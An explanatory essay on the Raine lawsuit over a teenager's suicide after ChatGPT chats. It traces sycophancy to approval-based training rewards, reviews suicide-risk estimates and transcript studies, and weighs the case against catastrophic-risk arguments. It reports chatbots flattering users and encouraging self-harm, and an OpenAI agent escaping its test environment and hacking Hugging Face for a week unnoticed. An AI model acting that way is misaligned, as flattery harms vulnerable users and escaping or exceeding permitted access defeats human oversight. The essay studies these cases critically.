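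An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad plan. A frank reply scores 0.7 on quality and 0.4 on user approval, while an agreeable reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only quality counts, the frank reply wins. With a 30% weight on approval, the totals are:

- Frank reply: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61
- Agreeable reply: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

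Training now favours the agreeable reply, although nobody at the company decided the model should flatter people. The ranking of the replies flips at a weight of about 29%, so a small change in the weight can reverse what the model learns.

A thumbs-up also records only how a user feels about one reply at that moment, so it can't show whether the user is better off a month later. A lonely user may well approve of every reply in a conversation that is making him more isolated. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

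OpenAI's checks did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI treated their approval as evidence that the update was sound, although user approval had helped to cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and went ahead with the release.

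Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before this update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death, but it illustrates a mechanism that may have affected earlier versions to a lesser degree. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and that it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. After withdrawing the April update, it restored the previous version, which may be the one Adam used in his last weeks. OpenAI called that version "more balanced", but it was comparing it with an extreme version, and its account gives no sycophancy score for either.

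OpenAI says GPT-5 is less sycophantic than its predecessors. Kirgis and colleagues confirmed this in the ChatGPT interface, where GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, false beliefs and bad advice. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and flattered the user more often than it pushed back.

OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable GPT-5 replies on a related test of emotional reliance rose from 51% in August 2025 to 98% in October. The starting score was low partly because the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. A large improvement on these known failures may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

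### How many users show signs of suicidal intent?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, a group that can overlap with the first.

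Because these signs are rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimates. If 150 of 100,000 users show such signs, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 135 users correctly and about 100 wrongly. More than 40% of its flags would be false. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

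The estimate also combines adults and children. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which uses OpenAI's percentages to track trends in chatbot incidents, cautions that treating conversations alike regardless of age may hide differences. A parent would want to know the rate among 16-year-olds and how ChatGPT replied to them.

Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT causes suicidal thoughts, worsens them or relieves them. People who are already in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is free and always available. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to follow ChatGPT users and similar people who did not use it or who used a safer version, then compare what happened to each group.

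A warning sign is not enough to tell who will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. OpenAI could not have predicted Adam's death from a classifier score. But a safeguard can be worthwhile without that foresight, because offering help to the other 96 or 97 people does them little harm if the company does it well.

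### What researchers have learned from transcripts

OpenAI says the complaint quotes "selective portions" of Adam's chats, and it has filed the full transcripts under seal, as PolitiFact reported. Researchers have therefore had to rely on the excerpts his parents' lawyers chose.

Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, analysed those excerpts as literary scholars would, alongside excerpts from other families' lawsuits. They describe a pattern of "affirmative narration", in which the chatbot accepts whatever the user offers and builds on it without resistance. In Adam's case, they argue, the replies portrayed ChatGPT as a loyal friend who was always present and was the only one who understood him. They find the same reassurances of presence in complaints about other users. This repetition suggests a tendency of the model rather than something specific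 to Adam's chats, although lawyers with similar claims would look for similar passages.

Roine and colleagues also attribute the pattern to training that maximises engagement. But a close reading of replies cannot establish how OpenAI trained the model. The company's account of the April update describes a reward for approval, not for time spent, and that could produce much the same replies. Roine and colleagues say they do not address whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

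Complete transcripts from other users make it possible to count how often chatbots show signs of sycophancy. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families did. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and on a sample its labels matched the majority view of human reviewers 78% of the time. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy.

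Two of the researchers manually checked every message the model had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%, or around seven cases. Even so few cases make the Raines' allegations harder to dismiss as a misreading of one teenager's chats.

All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking, and many came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary users. The researchers also found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average. They note that such messages could prolong a conversation or result from a user's deep involvement in it.

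If a court released all of Adam's transcripts, researchers could measure whether harmful replies became more frequent as his conversations grew longer, and whether those replies came before or after changes in what he wrote. These measurements would not settle causation, because the transcripts include no comparison case.

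## Whether the case informs work on catastrophic risk or distracts from it

Within two weeks of the Raines' lawsuit, Nate Soares cited Adam's death as a warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. He told The Guardian that chatbots' makers had not intended them to drive teenagers to suicide (Milmo, 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). He called the case the seed of a problem that would become catastrophic if AI grew smarter.

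### From a misbehaving chatbot to a loss of control

Arguing from a chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager harmful replies to an AI that people cannot control takes several steps, and the Raine case supports some of them much better than others.

| Step in the argument | What the Raine case adds |
|---|---|
| Training produces behaviour the developer did not want | Good evidence, if the quoted chats are authentic and OpenAI did not want such replies |
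| The behaviour reflects a stable aim that carries over to new situations | Very little, because a habit of agreeing with the user would explain the replies too |
| The problem persists or grows as models become more capable | Nothing directly, because the case concerns one model |
| A capable model acts to gain resources or avoid correction | Nothing, because GPT-4o only wrote replies |
| People fail to notice or intervene in time | Some evidence, if OpenAI's classifiers flagged the messages at the time and nobody acted |

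It matters for Soares's argument whether training gave GPT-4o something like an aim of pleasing users or a set of habits that long conversations bring out. If the model had such an aim, blocking one kind of flattery might only produce another, but if it had habits, more training on long conversations might be enough to correct them. Adam's chats are compatible with both explanations.

The evidence since 2025 mostly goes against a simple version of the argument about capability. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5, the more capable model, showed about a third as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-4o. Soares could reply that developers had by then learned to test for this failure, and that they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligent system. That is a serious argument, but Adam's death isn't evidence for it, because OpenAI was able to change its models afterwards.

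A later incident at OpenAI is more relevant to loss of control. In July 2026, one of its experimental agents, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers, exploited a software vulnerability to escape a testing environment. It then spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face, according to a letter from a coalition of states led by Iowa's attorney general (2026). The letter cites a Reuters report whose sources said that OpenAI did not notice for a week. GPT-4o did nothing comparable in Adam's case, but in both episodes OpenAI may not have acted on signs of trouble in its own systems.

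OpenAI also found GPT-4o hard to withdraw. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI craziness mitigation efforts* that the company tried to replace the model with GPT-5 but reversed course after users protested. It then began routing sensitive conversations to GPT-5, and users disliked that too. Users' attachment was enough to make a commercial developer hesitate, whether or not GPT-4o was trying to preserve itself. A more capable model could presumably inspire more attachment.

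In *AI #131 Part 1* (2025), Mowshowitz writes that "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that chatbots reinforce, matters "because of where it is going, not where it is now". He draws on a survey by the blogger Scott Alexander, whose 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases among the people close to them. Alexander assumed that each respondent knew about 150 people well enough to notice a case, which gives about one case per 8,000 people. He rounded this to a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000 for full psychosis in someone with no earlier risk factors.

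Mowshowitz considers a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000 acceptable given AI's benefits, but would find 1 in 1,000 much less so. At the lower rate, a service with 800 million users would still have 80,000 cases a year. Alexander's estimate depends heavily on who reads his blog and what they know about their acquaintances' mental health. It also concerns psychosis, not suicide, and a single survey cannot show whether the rate is rising.

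### Did the product work as designed?

Soares's argument starts from behaviour that nobody at OpenAI intended. But the plaintiffs and other families suing OpenAI allege that the outcomes were predictable and resulted from deliberate design choices, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). If they are right, OpenAI could control its model well enough but chose the wrong objective.

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against manipulative technology, attributes the harm in the seven suits that followed the Raines' to design tactics that maximise engagement. It says that in 2024 OpenAI made ChatGPT more human-like, more validating and always available so that users would keep talking and the company could collect their data. It points out that several of the people in those suits had used ChatGPT before the redesign.

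Comparing a person's chats before and after a redesign could be informative, although the person's health and circumstances also change over time. The Raine case allows no such comparison, because Adam started using ChatGPT months after GPT-4o's release. The claim about motive is also weaker than the claim about design. OpenAI clearly wanted a warm, agreeable chatbot that people would return to, but establishing whether it accepted the danger in order to collect data would require its internal documents.

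The two accounts conflict less if we separate the trait, agreeableness, from its consequences. A company can deliberately train a model to be agreeable without wanting it to agree with a suicidal teenager. OpenAI, for example, chose to use the reward for user approval that it described in 2025, but was surprised by how strongly that reward encouraged flattery.

A harm can also be unintended but expected. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, told The New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* quotes her as saying that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If Krueger is right, Soares can still say that OpenAI did not intend the harm, but he cannot say that it was a surprise. Her remark does not establish who at the company foresaw what, or whether anyone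 foresaw a case like Adam's.

If the main problem is incentives, then fines, lawsuits and regulation could lead companies to use methods they already have. If developers cannot reliably control what training produces, even a well-meaning company would fail, and stronger incentives would help mainly by getting companies to fund research or delay releases. OpenAI's large improvements after the lawsuit favour the incentives explanation for this particular harm, because they suggest that much of the problem was fixable once the company gave it priority.

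Even so, an explanation based on incentives is not necessarily reassuring about catastrophic risk. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, blames suicides and other harms on the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". The same race could lead a developer to release a dangerous system that it knew how to make safer.

### Did safety researchers overlook this harm?

In *For All Issues So Triable* (2025), Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that people working on AI safety should learn something about their priorities from the case. He says that hardly any of the millions of dollars spent on AI safety went to the issues the case raises, and that researchers had better methods for measuring whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon than for deciding how a chatbot should treat a troubled teenager. Ball includes his own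 writing in this criticism.

He makes a similar complaint about lawmakers, writing that the EU's AI Act, Colorado's SB 205 and two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, never mention sycophancy despite the work that went into them. This test is rather narrow because a law can cover a harm without naming its technical cause. The AI Act, for example, prohibits some manipulative techniques and some exploitation of vulnerabilities, including those due to age, when they cause significant harm.

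Ball's criticism of researchers holds up better, although alignment researchers had studied sycophancy since at least 2022. They often tested such things as whether a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, and did not yet have good tests of what sycophancy could do to a vulnerable person over several months. OpenAI's reliance on isolated self-harm prompts also fits Ball's description.

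Ball concludes that courts will find harms that experts miss. Lawsuits deal with injuries that have already happened, and he compares them to OpenAI's strategy of releasing models gradually and learning from the results. Raine gives his conclusion some support. Users had complained about GPT-4o's sycophancy months before the parents sued, but OpenAI published its account of how safeguards weaken in long conversations on the day the suit was filed.

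Mowshowitz agrees that the suit is "the system working as designed" and thinks OpenAI should at least have to settle. In his view, proposed AI laws don't need to address such cases, because ordinary tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, can handle them.

Society can learn from a lawsuit only if it survives the harm and a plaintiff can trace that harm to a defendant. A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs many times what the company is worth, so the threat of a suit gives it too little reason to prevent such a disaster. Courts are also slow, and more than a year after the Raines sued, none had decided whether ChatGPT was defective.

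A reader commenting on Ball's essay argued that lawsuits could not deal fairly and quickly with large numbers of common claims. When cars were new, courts settled disputes about accidents case by case, but compulsory insurance and heavy regulation later replaced most of that work. The concern is practical because lawyers expect 50 or more suits in the coordinated California proceeding. Ball wants legislation to guide judges, along with technical standards for the care that developers owe to children and people in distress.

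Ball also argues that the case and catastrophic risk raise the same questions about when an AI should refuse a user's request, who decides, and what happens when someone runs a freely downloadable model at home, where the developer cannot monitor it. These questions apply directly to bioweapons, where a model must also refuse users who want dangerous help.

The case's lessons apply less well to loss of control. GPT-4o allegedly went along with a user too readily, whereas the worry about loss of control is that a system will pursue something none of its users or developers want. Research on one failure may still help with the other, because flawed training rewards can cause both, and developers need tests of long interactions and reliable alerts to detect either.

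Another reader said that caring about one risk need not exclude caring about the other, and asked whether the essay implied that bioweapons work had taken attention away from self-harm. Ball answered "Definitely not!" He wrote that the two need not be "rivalrous" and that research on them is complementary because the issues are similar. This is convincing for knowledge, since a better test of long conversations can serve both purposes, but less convincing for staff, money and time before a launch, which a company has to divide.

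### Two opposite complaints about distraction

Some critics of the AI industry believe that catastrophic risk is the distraction. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that warnings of AI destroying humanity are hype that draws attention away from existing harm. Muldowney and Bender (2025) described Adam's death as possibly "another preventable loss of life" in *Are We Supposed to Celebrate Lethal Technology?*, written for the newsletter of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast Bender co-hosts.

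Bender also objects to describing language models as if they understood or wanted things. Soares can defend part of his argument without such language, because a program can produce output its developer didn't want even if the program itself wants nothing. His conclusion about superintelligence is harder to defend without it, because that conclusion depends on systems that pursue goals effectively, however we describe their internal processes.

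GPT-4o's launch partly fits the critics' complaint, since OpenAI tested for catastrophic risks but apparently not for how the model would treat a depressed teenager over several weeks. However, the rush to launch reportedly shortened the catastrophic-risk tests too, so it seems to have limited both kinds of testing more than either limited the other.

The opposite complaint is that child-safety cases use up political attention that catastrophic risk needs. Mowshowitz comes close to this in *AI #131 Part 2* (2025), though he does not use Raine to make the point. He discusses Nevada and Illinois laws that restrict AI in mental healthcare, then calls bills on the safety of the most advanced models "more important". He ranks the two kinds of law but does not argue that one prevents the other. To support that claim, he would need evidence that lawmakers who took up chatbots and children would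 otherwise have worked on catastrophic risk.

California's recent legislation is slight evidence against such a trade-off. In autumn 2025, the state adopted both SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The two causes also share some opponents. Mowshowitz cites a Wall Street Journal report that Silicon Valley was putting more than $100 million into political groups opposed to strict AI regulation, and that the backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The main group said it wanted sensible guardrails, not total deregulation.

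Some legal definitions still separate the two agendas. According to Ball's summary of SB 53, written while it was still a bill, a catastrophic risk was one in which a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that contributed to hundreds of suicides would not meet the threshold for deaths, because each would be a separate incident. Lawmakers who want developers to report such a pattern have to write another rule.

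### Does liability lead to surveillance?

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology policy site Techdirt, objects that holding AI companies liable for users' suicides pushes them to monitor private conversations. A company that could lose a lawsuit for missing a warning sign has a reason to search every conversation for them, and to alert someone whenever it is unsure. People who fear being reported may stop talking about suicidal thoughts, to a chatbot or to anyone else.

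The remedies the Raines requested give him grounds for concern. They include age verification, mandatory reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Mowshowitz shares some of this worry. He values having something people can talk to without social consequences, and opposes AIs reporting users to the authorities even "for their own good".

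OpenAI was already monitoring some conversations when the Raines sued. In its August 2025 statement, the company said that human reviewers examined chats in which users appeared to be planning to harm others, and that it might refer an imminent threat to the police. It was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The Raines' suit therefore cannot have caused the monitoring, although a general fear of liability might have.

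Monitoring can also be more or less intrusive. Software can detect danger and change ChatGPT's reply without showing the chat to an employee, and OpenAI can alert a 16-year-old's parents without also calling the police about adult users. Masnick's objection is strongest against a legal standard that penalises companies for every missed warning but never for a false alarm. Courts could reduce the problem by asking whether a company responded reasonably to what it already knew.

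Companies face the same trade-off with catastrophic misuse, because a developer that wants to catch someone planning a biological attack must also look for signs in private chats. Developers can't do either kind of monitoring when people run a model on their own computers. One of Ball's readers reported that during a contest they got gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model, to encourage suicide. This is one person's example, probably chosen because it was alarming, but OpenAI would get no alert about a similar conversation on a private computer.

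### Children and rogue agents in the same lawsuits

State governments have begun to combine the two concerns. Florida used Adam's death to illustrate the danger to minors in its June 2026 suit (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). After the Hugging Face hack in July, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about its oversight of AI agents (Iowa's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They also told the company to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it could run them safely. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation under consumer protection law and said the incident had shown that people's worst fears about AI "are not just theoretical".

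On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, and treat sycophancy as a way of manipulating users and making them dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of releasing AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

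Idaho goes furthest, listing lost loved ones and cyberattacks alongside "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The complaints also mention OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. That grievance previously came mostly from people worried about future AI, such as the former OpenAI researcher Jan Leike, but the states now use it to argue that OpenAI misled consumers.

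OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. The company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, so the states' examples may all predate it. But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of its protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

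The eight suits are weaker evidence of a broad political shift than their number suggests. The states share the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states also have a practical reason to emphasize harm to children. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state.

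Consumer protection law makes it easy for the states to combine these claims, because they can allege that OpenAI misrepresented its safety without showing that a flattering chatbot and a hacking agent failed for the same reason. A ruling for the states might therefore neither support nor weaken Soares's argument. It also might not improve safety, because a company that loses a case about misleading promises can respond by promising less instead of making safer products.
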